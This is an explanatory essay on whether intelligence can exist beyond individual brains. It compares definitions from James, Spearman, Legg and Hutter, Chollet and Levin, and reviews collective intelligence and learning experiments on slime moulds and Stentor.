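# Can Intelligence Exist at Scales Other Than the Individual Brain? The Criteria and the Evidence

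## What does it mean for intelligence to exist at another scale?

The word "intelligence" usually refers to a trait of individual animals with brains. Psychologists measure it in people, and students of animal behaviour look for it in crows and octopuses. Over roughly the past century, biologists, sociologists and computer scientists have also applied the word to single cells, ant colonies, companies, markets, forests and even the whole Earth. Some mean it as a figure of speech. Others mean it literally and hold that a colony or a cell solves problems in the same sense that a crow does, though the problems may be simpler and the mechanisms different.

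Whether intelligence literally exists at other scales depends on how the word is defined. Many defenders of the claim, including Levin and Resnik (2026) in *Mind Everywhere*, use a definition that goes back to the psychologist William James: a system is intelligent if it can reach the same goal in more than one way. The biologist Michael Levin had earlier illustrated the idea with a magnet, which moves towards its counterpart until something blocks the direct path, and then stops (McMillen and Levin, 2024, *Collective intelligence*). An intelligent system looks for another way round. Stricter definitions exist, and almost every candidate's status depends on which one is used, but James's is enough to show what people are arguing about.

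Scale means the size and level of organisation at which someone describes a system, such as that of a molecule, cell, organism, group, society or planet. Most things can be described at several scales. Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, point out that a psychologist may credit a clever act to a person while a neuroscientist credits the same act to several interacting brain regions. Saying that intelligence exists at another scale therefore means that the system described at that level is itself intelligent, not just something inside it or someone observing it.

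### The candidates

Some candidates for intelligence are smaller than a brain. Immune cells have no neurons, yet *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) describes them as evaluating threats and adapting their responses to past encounters.

Others are collectives whose members have brains. A collective is a system whose parts act partly on their own and influence one another. In an ant colony, the classic example, thousands of insects find food, raise young and defend a nest with no ant in charge. Companies and markets are collectives of people.

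The case for intelligence in a system as large as a forest rests on its trees and fungi, which have no brains, and the signals that pass between them. Evolution by natural selection also has no brain, but it is an odder candidate because it is a process without a body. People call it intelligent because it produces workable designs that no one planned.

The remaining group is machines, which have no fixed scale. One program may run on a phone or across a warehouse of computers, and several programs may work as a team. ChatGPT can hold a convincing conversation, but that ability comes from a design and training process that people chose, which raises the question of whose competence an observer is seeing.

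These groups overlap, because engineers build some systems whose activity comes from living cells. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a survey of natural, artificial and hybrid systems, includes "xenobots", tiny moving constructs that researchers assemble from animal cells, and networks of living neurons on a chip.

### Scale and substrate

The candidates differ from a brain in both size and substrate. Substrate is the physical material and structure in which a process runs, such as neurons, silicon chips or people exchanging messages. Arguments about intelligence at other scales often shift from one difference to the other.

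Scale is distinct from substrate. A company is far larger than a brain, but it consists of people, and every decision in it may pass through somebody's head. A slime mould has no neurons at any size. Cellular slime moulds change scale during their lives while their substrate stays the same. Falandays and colleagues describe how they feed and reproduce for a time as separate cells, then gather and behave much like one multicellular organism.

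| System | Scale | Substrate |
|---|---|---|
| A person | organism | neurons |
| A company | group | many human brains, with documents and computers |
| An ant colony | group | many insect brains, with chemical signals |
| A cellular slime mould | cell, then group of cells | cells without neurons |
| A forest | community of many species | mostly plants, fungi and microbes |
| An AI language model | no fixed scale | silicon chips running a network modelled on neurons |

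Whether intelligence occurs above or below the level of the single organism is a separate question from whether it occurs without a brain-like substrate, meaning neurons or an artificial network modelled on them (how close the likeness must be is disputed). A well-run company bears on the first question but not the second. An intelligent ant colony would not show that intelligence needs no brain, because each ant has one. Conversely, even if intelligence requires neurons, that is no reason to deny it to a colony or a company, since both contain many neurons.

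Even the line between one brain and many is less sharp than it seems. McMillen and Levin distinguish solid brains, whose neurons mostly stay in place, from "liquid brains" such as ant colonies, whose parts move around and keep changing which others they interact with. On this view, an ordinary brain is also a collective of neurons.

Levin and his co-authors also rank systems by the reach of their goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) defines a system's "cognitive light cone" as the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. A single cell's largest goal is a metabolic or physiological state, within a few microns and a few minutes. Amphibian cells acting together can rebuild a lost limb, a goal far beyond the reach of any one of them. People, especially in organised societies, can work towards outcomes far away in both space and time. The measure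 helps correct the idea that bigger means smarter, since a forest covers more ground than a mouse and may still have a smaller light cone. But it applies only to systems with goals, so somebody would first have to identify a state that the forest as a whole restores after a disturbance.

### Intelligence, cognition, agency and consciousness

Four words turn up together in this debate, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from swapping one for another.

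Intelligence, in James's sense, comes in degrees. Levin and Resnik say that its lowest forms require only persistence and some flexibility in pursuing a goal, and they do not attribute anything like human thought to groups of cells. Dodig-Crnkovic defines intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to learn, solve problems and adapt behaviour to experience or a changing environment.

Cognition, a wider notion than intelligence, is the taking in, storing and using of information to guide behaviour. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison uses information in this way, whether or not it could find a new route to the food if the usual one were blocked. *Cognition spaces* uses the phrase "basal cognition" for such minimal capacities in systems that lack neurons. Usage varies, though. According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review of the debate over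 plant intelligence, botanists often use "intelligence" loosely, for any capacity to modify behaviour in ways that improve survival, while "cognition" is a technical term that, for some researchers, requires internal representations of the world. Researchers can therefore agree about what a root does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent or cognitive.

Agency is having goals and acting to reach them. Levin and Resnik's standard for agency is low enough to include viruses, corporations, computer programs and household thermostats. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and acts to close the gap. It shows how agency differs from intelligence, because it has a goal but only one way of reaching it. If the boiler breaks, it can't heat the house another way.

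Their practical criterion is that a system has a goal if tools such as control theory help an observer predict and steer it. This makes claims about goals testable, which is its great merit. It also makes the detection of agency depend on the observer, as they accept. A sceptic can reply that describing a system as having a goal may be useful even if the goal does not belong to the system, and much of the dispute about markets and ecosystems depends on whether this objection holds.

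A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Intelligence does not imply consciousness. Levin and Resnik write that an agent need not be conscious or even alive, although they associate the highest forms of intelligence with consciousness. McMillen and Levin make no claim about the first-person experience of the collectives they study. So evidence that a company is intelligent would not show that it feels anything, and the oddity of a company having feelings is no reason to deny that it is intelligent. The word "sentience" can mislead here. Dodig-Crnkovic attributes a degree of it to every living thing, but for bacteria she means a functional preference for good conditions over bad ones, without subjective experience.

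### Three claims about groups

People tend to use the term "collective intelligence" for three different claims about groups. To see the difference, suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a fever, a rash and some confusion, and a team made up of a junior doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and an infection specialist has to work out why.

A member of a group may think better inside it than alone. For example, a junior doctor explains a case aloud, a nurse asks when the rash began, and the doctor realises that she had the order of the symptoms wrong. The improvement is in her own thinking. Comparing the diagnoses she makes after such conversations with those she makes alone would test the claim.

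One possibility is that the group's output is better than its members' output. If the four of them write their diagnoses on cards without speaking and a clerk takes the most common answer, that answer might be right more often over a few hundred patients than any of the four, even though nobody has thought any better than usual. This is aggregation, the combining of separate judgements into one, and a spreadsheet could do the clerk's part. Beating the average member is easier than beating the best one, and a team with one outstanding diagnostician can do worse than she would alone because the others outvote her.

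Or the group itself may be intelligent. In that case, the team as a whole reaches a goal by different means. If the scanner fails, the team gets its answer from a laboratory test. When the specialist goes home, the night shift continues her reasoning from the handover notes. After a missed case, the ward rewrites its checklist, which goes on improving diagnoses after everyone who wrote it has left. Good results alone would not establish that the group is intelligent. An observer would have to put obstacles in the team's way, see whether it recovers, and rule out that the recovery came from one senior doctor giving orders.

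Each of these claims can be true without the others. The cards can outperform every doctor even if no group is thinking. A slow, mediocre team that does worse than its best member could still be intelligent as a team, just as a poor chess player still thinks. Conversation can improve every member's thinking without making the final vote better than the best member's judgment. Common definitions don't distinguish between these claims. The definition Falandays and colleagues begin with, adaptive behaviour that groups achieve through their members' interactions, fits both the rewritten checklist and the helpful chat.

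The claim that the group itself is intelligent is also the hardest to pin down. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025), which is mainly about animal groups, lists as an open question whether collectives can reason in ways their members cannot, for instance by ruling out alternatives. Suppose the pharmacist knows that the symptoms must come from either an infection or a drug, and the nurse knows that the infection test was negative. Together, these facts imply that the drug is the cause. Once the two talk, however, one of them will draw that conclusion, and the team's inference is then just that person's inference. In a clear case of group reasoning, the conclusion would guide what the team does even though no member had drawn it.

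### A short history

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made versions of more than one of these claims. In the *Rules of the Sociological Method* (1895) he argued that society is more than the sum of its individuals, just as a living cell has properties that its molecules lack, and that a group thinks and acts quite differently from the way its members would in isolation. He added that this collective consciousness need not have a separate personal existence. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) he went further, calling it "a consciousness of consciousnesses", but his most concrete argument there is about what society does for individual minds. An animal can find its way home by sensation alone, but people who plan a joint hunt must agree on a date, so they need a shared concept of time. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture prepared for August 1910 and published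 in 1911, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that the colony is literally an organism. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the sterile workers to the rest of its body. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen will raise new ones. If the queen is lost, a worker often begins to lay eggs, though she cannot fully replace the queen. Wheeler rejected "entelechy", the non-physical controlling agent that the biologist Hans Driesch had proposed to explain such repairs. He argued that the colony was an organism but not that it was intelligent, a claim that came later.

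The novelist H. G. Wells treated intelligence on the largest social scale as something still to be built. In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) complained that universities, research institutes and school systems were "unco-ordinated ganglia", and proposed connecting them through a world encyclopaedia and a reformed education. Current work focuses more on finding intelligence than on building it, much of it under the name "diverse intelligences". The Templeton World Charity Foundation began a programme of that name in 2016. In *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025), it announced nearly $2.8 million for centres at Princeton, St Andrews and Macquarie. The plans for St Andrews include research on plant, swarm and distributed cognition. On its page *Intelligence*, the John Templeton Foundation promises more than $60 million in grants over three years from 2026, for research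 on subjects ranging from cells and bee colonies to prediction markets and machines. It also wants grantees to study what people mean by intelligence.

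## What counts as intelligence, and do the definitions require a brain?

James's definition, reaching a goal by different means, is one of many. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and none has won general agreement. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares the leading ones using a method the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed for the word "probability". Carnap held that a definition of a vague everyday term is more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong. He judged it by how close it stays to ordinary usage, how exact and simple it is, and how much it helps scientists find general laws. Zoologists made such a choice when they narrowed "fish" to exclude whales and seals. Calling an ant colony intelligent would instead widen the meaning of "intelligent".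 Whether to widen it is a matter of judgement, but whether a colony meets an agreed definition is a question of fact.

### Two definitions from psychology

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The g factor is the statistical factor behind that tendency, and some psychologists define intelligence as g. To estimate it, researchers give many people a varied set of tests, measure how the scores correlate, and find the single factor that best accounts for the correlations. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g to physical fitness. Scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor from them, but even the fittest person could not cope with most places in the universe.

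So g describes how people differ on tasks that people can do. The method is not confined to individuals, and researchers have applied the same factor analysis to the scores of small groups. But it needs a population of test-takers, so a single ant colony has no g until somebody tests many colonies on many tasks. It is unclear what tests a forest could take. The method also assumes that test-takers have not prepared a separate trick for each kind of question, which is a safe assumption for people but not for software. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a machine made of special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else.

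James's criterion applies to a single system facing an obstacle and doesn't require a population. In 1890 he contrasted iron filings, which, like Levin's magnet, get stuck when a card blocks their way, with Shakespeare's Romeo, who climbs the wall between himself and Juliet or looks for another way. He also compared air bubbles, which rise through water and stay trapped under an upturned jar, with a frog, which swims down, away from the air it is trying to reach, and passes under the rim to come up outside.

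James offered this as a sign of mind in general, not of intelligence, and he took it for granted that mental life depends directly on the brain. Yet he also discussed an experiment in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot, and when they amputated that foot, it often used the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded that the spinal cord was pursuing an end, since if the acid had merely triggered a movement, the frog would have kept moving the stump. James set out their reasoning without endorsing it. The frog still had neurons, and its nervous system had evolved together with a brain, so at most the experiment shows that such an animal can meet James's criterion after losing its brain.

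### Achieving goals in many environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that applied equally to people, dogs, flies and programs. They found that psychologists' definitions tend to involve a goal, an environment the individual does not fully know, and some ability to adapt. They combined these into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then wrote as a formula.

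The formula rests on a simple picture. An agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, much as a dog's goal in training is to collect biscuits. The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

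- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, described by a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
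- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth.
- $\Sigma$ means adding up the weighted results over every environment in the set.
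- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but people who write intelligence tests would mark that answer wrong.

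An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that carries little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations would rank higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

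Legg and Hutter intended the definition to cover any hardware, whether silicon or biological neurons, and the formula places no condition on what happens inside the agent. Two difficulties limit its use on colonies and companies. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so nobody can compute the score of a person or a market. Somebody also has to choose the reward. For an ant colony it might be food brought home or the number of daughter colonies, and the choice could change the ranking. Legg and Hutter run into the same problem with animals, since bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

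### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. He imagined a program that stores an enormous number of game situations and, in each new one, copies the action from the most similar stored situation. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would still have almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar.

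He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither could have known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. This explains why playing chess well is impressive in a person but perhaps should not be in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things, while a chess program's strength may come only from the cleverness of its engineers.

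Chollet writes that markets, companies, science as an institution and biological evolution all fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people withhold the word only because these systems are not human-like enough. But his own measure would be of little use for assessing them. He rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter propose, arguing that intelligence always has a scope and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can yet assess properly. He thinks a fair test should presuppose roughly the knowledge a human infant has about objects, agents, small numbers and space. An ant colony might acquire new foraging skills quickly, but a test designed for humans would not detect this.

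Later work has both narrowed and widened this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a benchmark in a series that Chollet began, measures efficiency as the number of moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment on first contact. This makes people and machines easy to compare. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of intelligence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends the measure to organisms. It weighs gains in competence against the data, energy, development and time they require, and counts them only while the system keeps itself viable. A cell or a colony could in principle earn a score, but the score would depend on how a researcher weights energy against time, so the paper recommends reporting each quantity beside the total.

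### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, start from the thought that a problem is a space of possible states, of which only a few are solutions. An intelligent system avoids most of the useless ones. Their measure is

$$\text{search efficiency} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{cost of random search}}{\text{cost the system actually incurs}}\right)$$

Suppose food is in one of 1,000 boxes. A rat that opens boxes at random, forgetting which it has tried, needs 1,000 openings on average. Search efficiency is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of that number to the number another rat needs, so each additional point means one-tenth as many openings. A rat with a good nose that needs 10 openings has a ratio of 100 and scores 2. A rat that needs 1,000 scores 0, and one that keeps returning to the wrong corner and needs 2,000 scores about −0.3.

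Chis-Ciure and Levin apply this to an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling 100 micrometres (about ten times its own length) towards a chemical signal. Cells wandering at random spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and dividing the square of the distance by that rate gives a random search time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Cells following the signal take about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster and gives a search efficiency of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks halves the random search time and lowers the efficiency to 1.88 to 2.00, so the result holds up fairly well.

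Their other case is much more dramatic but much less secure. In earlier experiments, biologists kept planarian flatworms in barium chloride, which destroyed the heads of about 83% of them within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 genes differed in activity between these heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those genes, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. Even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives a search efficiency of about 21.

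Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative because it counts few genes and many searching cells. But it also favors the worm by assuming that nine correct changes are worth no more than none. If each change helped a little by itself, and the cells that found one passed it on, 100,000 cells could try every single-gene change in one 30-hour cycle. Ten such cycles would take under two weeks, less time than the worms needed. This process is not blind search in the paper's sense, because it keeps its successes, but it shows how much of the 21 comes from the way the problem is set up. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the measure is only as good as its random baseline, and they see a benefit in forcing researchers to state that baseline openly.

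The measure applies to anything for which an observer can specify states, moves, costs and a goal. That could be a network of molecules, a worm, a person or a firm.

### Where the agent ends

None of these five definitions mentions neurons. Of the seventy or so in Legg and Hutter's collection, one is explicitly about the brain. The psychologist Hans Eysenck defined "Intelligence A" as the brain's anatomy and physiology, but he listed it beside two other senses of the word, which concern everyday behaviour and test scores. Several other entries refer to "mental" ability or a property of "mind", but these require a brain only if one assumes that only brains have minds.

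Another restriction is easier to overlook. The first recurring feature that Legg and Hutter listed from the collection is that intelligence belongs to "an individual agent" interacting with its environment. The skin marks the boundary of a person or a dog well enough, but it is unclear whether a company includes its contractors and software, or whether an ant colony includes its scent trails on the ground. Anyone who claims that such a system is intelligent must first define its boundary.

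*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every claim of agency depends on this choice of boundary and on three others: what counts as the cause of an action, as pursuit of a goal and as genuine adaptation. The paper treats all four choices as arbitrary. That seems too strong for boundaries at least, because some are far more useful than others. If we drew the boundary around half the ants in a nest, we could hardly explain what they did without constantly referring to the other half.

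Still, where we draw a system's boundary can reverse the verdict. Chollet observes that a program may cope with a situation it has never met because its developer had met it and built in a response. The program alone has then generalised to something new, but the program and developer taken together have not.

### Are the definitions too generous?

Critics say that definitions this broad admit things nobody would call intelligent. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, a dammed river rises until it finds a way over or round the dam and on to the sea, and a falling stone takes a direct path to the ground. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) adds crystals, hurricanes and flames, which all build or maintain order. It proposes to count only internal structure that helps a system predict its surroundings, guide its actions and keep its options open when disturbed.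 The philosopher Fred Adams, whose criticism Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss, thinks that words such as "learning" and "decision" become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells, because cognition proper involves representing the world in ways that can be false.

Some researchers accept that a broad definition of intelligence may include unlikely candidates. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) concedes that a pile of sand could qualify under its definition, but argues that people trying to build intelligence will not spend time on sand. That may satisfy an engineer, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a doubtful case, such as a forest, is intelligent.

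The more common reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat it as a gradient, and Chollet as a spectrum, so it is not a problem if a thermostat has a tiny amount. The stone is a harder case because it should have none, yet its score on the search-efficiency measure depends on how an observer classifies gravity. If gravity is a constraint that only lets the stone move down, a random search would follow the same path and the stone scores 0, but if gravity is the stone's way of choosing among all directions, the stone does far better than a random walk. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random search to face the same constraints as the system, which suggests a score of 0, but the observer still has to decide what the constraints are.

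James's frog went down in order to come up. A river never makes this kind of detour. When it flows into a closed basin, it ends there as a lake, and when it rises behind a dam, the water is only piling up until a lower path opens. The most revealing obstacle for testing intelligence is therefore one that a system can pass only by moving away from its goal for a while.

The definitions diverge widely when applied to a thermostat and a chess program. Legg and Hutter themselves rated Deep Blue, and Chollet discusses chess programs at length. The remaining entries follow from the definitions.

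| Definition | Thermostat | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's g factor | no score, since it cannot take varied tests | no score, since it has only one skill |
| James's fixed end and varying means | one end, one means | many routes to checkmate, no other end |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | very low | very low, below a simple learning program |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | none | little or none, because the engineers acquired the skill |
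| Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency | small but positive | enormous, within chess |

If switching the heating on and off at random took twice as long as the thermostat to warm a cold room, the thermostat's search efficiency would be about 0.3. Deep Blue's search efficiency in chess is very high, because random moves would almost never beat a strong player, yet Deep Blue sits near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's scale. Both measures come in degrees, but this answers the objection only if one also specifies what each measures. A high score in one problem space implies nothing about any other.

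*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, partly because circumstances can stop a capable system from acting, and that a thermostat merely reacts, with no internal process for weighing alternatives. Requiring such a process excludes the thermostat but not Deep Blue, since weighing alternative moves was most of what the machine did. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves its own notion of agency for systems that deliberate, but allows that other fields may need other notions. That seems sensible, provided that each argument keeps to one notion.

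### Five tests

Choosing a single definition would settle many cases in advance. James's definition would count a great many living things as intelligent, while Chollet's would in practice exclude anything that cannot attempt a human puzzle. Using five tests drawn from several definitions gives each candidate more than one way to succeed or fail.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
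| Goal test | Does the system reach the same outcome by different routes when something obstructs it? | James |
| Learning test | Does past experience improve its later performance? | Chollet |
| Generality test | Does its competence extend to problems that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for? | Legg and Hutter, and Spearman's g |
| Gain test | Does the whole do better than its best member working alone under the same conditions? | search efficiency, with the best member replacing random search |
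| Ownership test | Does the competence come from the system's own organisation, and not from a designer, one member or the observer's description? | Chollet on chess programs, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* |

These five tests are a provisional way to compare very different systems. No published definition contains all five. Levin and his co-authors would give most weight to the goal test, and Chollet to learning and generality. Adams would want evidence that a system can misrepresent the world, which none of the five measures directly. A system can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree, and none of the tests requires a brain.

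The learning test is weaker than Chollet's definition because any improvement counts, however slow. But improvement still presupposes a goal, so a river that deepens its bed is not learning unless it has one. The generality test is hard to apply to organisms because nobody has a full list of the problems their ancestors faced. Experimenters work around this by using conditions that were probably rare or absent in the past, such as barium for flatworms.

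The gain test applies only to systems with members. It shows whether organising the members added anything, provided the best member gets the same time and information as the group. A group can fail the test and still be intelligent.

Ownership is the most contentious of the five. Even people owe their competence to evolution, parents and teachers, so the test should be whether a system can now adjust without help, not whether it made itself. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

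## Can cells and organisms without neurons learn and solve problems?

Single-celled life is about 3.8 billion years old and multicellular life only about 800 million, according to *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*. For most of the history of life, then, cells found food and avoided harm without a nervous system. Researchers in basal cognition look for simple forms of memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and cells without neurons. They assume that animal cognition evolved from such abilities (Sims 2023, *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*), and they want experiments rather than intuitions to decide which organisms have them. Many of the experiments are good, but some of the conclusions go well beyond the results.

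### Slime moulds and short routes

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends most of its life as one giant cell with many nuclei, spread over a surface as a web of tubes. The cellular slime moulds mentioned earlier are a different group, whose cells stay separate even when they gather. Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his team put *Physarum* in a maze with oat flakes at two exits. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and detours until only one tube remained, along the shortest route between the flakes.

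The tubes do the work. Their walls contract rhythmically, about once every two minutes, and push fluid back and forth. A tube that carries a lot of fluid grows wider, and a wider tube carries more fluid. Tubes that carry little shrink and disappear. Researchers model the flow with the equation for a liquid moving slowly through a pipe:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{D_{ij}}{L_{ij}}\,(p_i - p_j)$$

- $Q_{ij}$ is the flow through the tube from junction $i$ to junction $j$.
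- $D_{ij}$ is the tube's conductivity, which rises with its width.
- $L_{ij}$ is its length.
- $p_i - p_j$ is the difference in pressure between its two ends.

Suppose two equally wide tubes in a slime mold join the same two oat flakes, one tube is twice as long as the other, and the total flow stays constant. The short tube carries twice as much fluid as the long one. If each tube's conductivity then becomes proportional to the flow it just carried, the flow ratio rises to 4 to 1 in the next round and 8 to 1 in the one after. By the tenth round the short tube carries about a thousand times as much fluid, and the long one has almost disappeared, though no part of the cell has compared the two routes. *An Improved Physarum polycephalum Algorithm for the Shortest Path Problem* uses the same feedback to find short paths on a computer.

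Nakagaki's team later arranged oat flakes in the pattern of the towns around Tokyo and let *Physarum* connect them. According to *Rules for biologically inspired adaptive network design* (2010), the resulting networks were comparable with the real rail system in total length, efficiency and fault tolerance (how well a network copes with the loss of a link). The team also built a computer model that reproduced the networks, although *Model organism as boundary object* points out that it had adjustable parameters. Any short, robust network joining the same points will look similar, so the likeness to Tokyo's rail system is less remarkable than it sounds. It is more interesting that a cell with no overview of the map found such a network.

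Neither experiment posed the kind of problem that James's frog solved. A cell that already fills a maze never has to move away from its food to reach it. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues did pose that problem by putting food behind a U-shaped barrier, so that *Physarum* had to back out of the trap. Sims lists this work as evidence of spatial memory. The cell leaves slime behind as it crawls and tends to avoid slime it meets again, so its trail serves as a record of where it has been. Most of the cells got out on clean gel, but most failed when the researchers had coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, which made the trail useless.

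### Can a slime mould get used to something?

Habituation is a gradual loss of response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) describes a test for it in the single-celled slime mould *Physarum*. Once a day, each slime mould had to cross a bridge of gel to reach fresh food. Some bridges contained quinine, which *Physarum* avoids, and others were plain. The slime moulds were reluctant to cross the quinine at first, but became less so over five days. After a period without quinine, their aversion returned.

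The team also had to rule out fatigue or a loss of chemical sense in the cells. Cells that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. In *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, a different group repeated the quinine experiment and reported habituation after four days.

Two slime moulds of the same strain can fuse into one cell. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) fused slime moulds habituated to a repellent with others that had never encountered it. The merged cell tolerated the repellent, even when most of the partners were inexperienced, provided that the fusion had lasted long enough. This raises the question of what the habituated slime moulds passed on.

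### Stentor

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds and anchors itself at its narrow end. At the start of the twentieth century, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly squirted an irritating powder at the species *Stentor roeseli*. He reported that it bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia (the hairs that sweep in food), then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Biologists stopped believing this after two behaviourists failed to reproduce it in 1967, but the behaviourists had used another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims away readily.

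Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. His powder rarely worked, so they used plastic beads suspended in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. Forty-four cells eventually detached, all after contracting. Among cells that both contracted and showed a milder response, either bending or changing how their cilia beat, the milder response came first in 40 of 44. Few cells went through the whole sequence, and behaviour varied a great deal between cells.

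The final choice, between contracting again and letting go, seemed random, with about half of the cells still attached leaving after each contraction. A cell that had contracted five times was no more likely to leave than one that had contracted once. At that step, at least, the cell does not seem to track how many times contracting has failed, and Dexter and colleagues themselves distinguish the sequence from habituation and conditioning.

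They describe the cell as "changing its mind" when a response does not work. But they could not tell whether the cells were reacting to each squirt or to azide building up over several, so a stronger response may just be a reaction to a larger dose. They also timed each squirt by eye and set aside no fixed period for watching undisturbed cells, although in 70 checks before stimulation they saw one of the four behaviours only 10 times. A cleaner test would stop the irritation for half of the cells as soon as they bent, keep the dose equal, and see whether only the others switched to another behaviour.

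*Stentor coeruleus* is a better subject for studying learning. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports the largest experiment so far. A Harvard team tapped dishes of cells from below 60 times, waited one to five hours, and tapped them another 60 times. The team tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of timing and recorded whether each cell contracted after each tap, 144,000 responses in all. The cells contracted less and less often during the first series, largely recovered during the break, and habituated faster the second time.

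A single fading trace does not easily explain the faster second round. If one quantity, such as the concentration of some molecule, set how responsive a cell was, a cell that had regained its old responsiveness would also habituate at its old speed. Some slower-fading change must have outlasted the recovery, so the team's model has two linked memories, one that fades within hours and one that persists.

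Some of the chemistry behind habituation in *Stentor* is now known, and UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) compares it to that of human neurons. The study it describes, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found that drugs that block the making of new proteins made *Stentor* habituate faster, the opposite of their effect in animals. The memory also survived cell division, which a memory stored in the connections between neurons could not do.

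Associative learning, in which an organism connects one event with another, is more demanding. Other researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce earlier claims of it in *Stentor*'s relatives. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a new attempt, reported in 2026 by the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman and his colleagues. Every 45 seconds they gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one. After about ten pairs, more cells contracted at the weak tap, and then the response faded.

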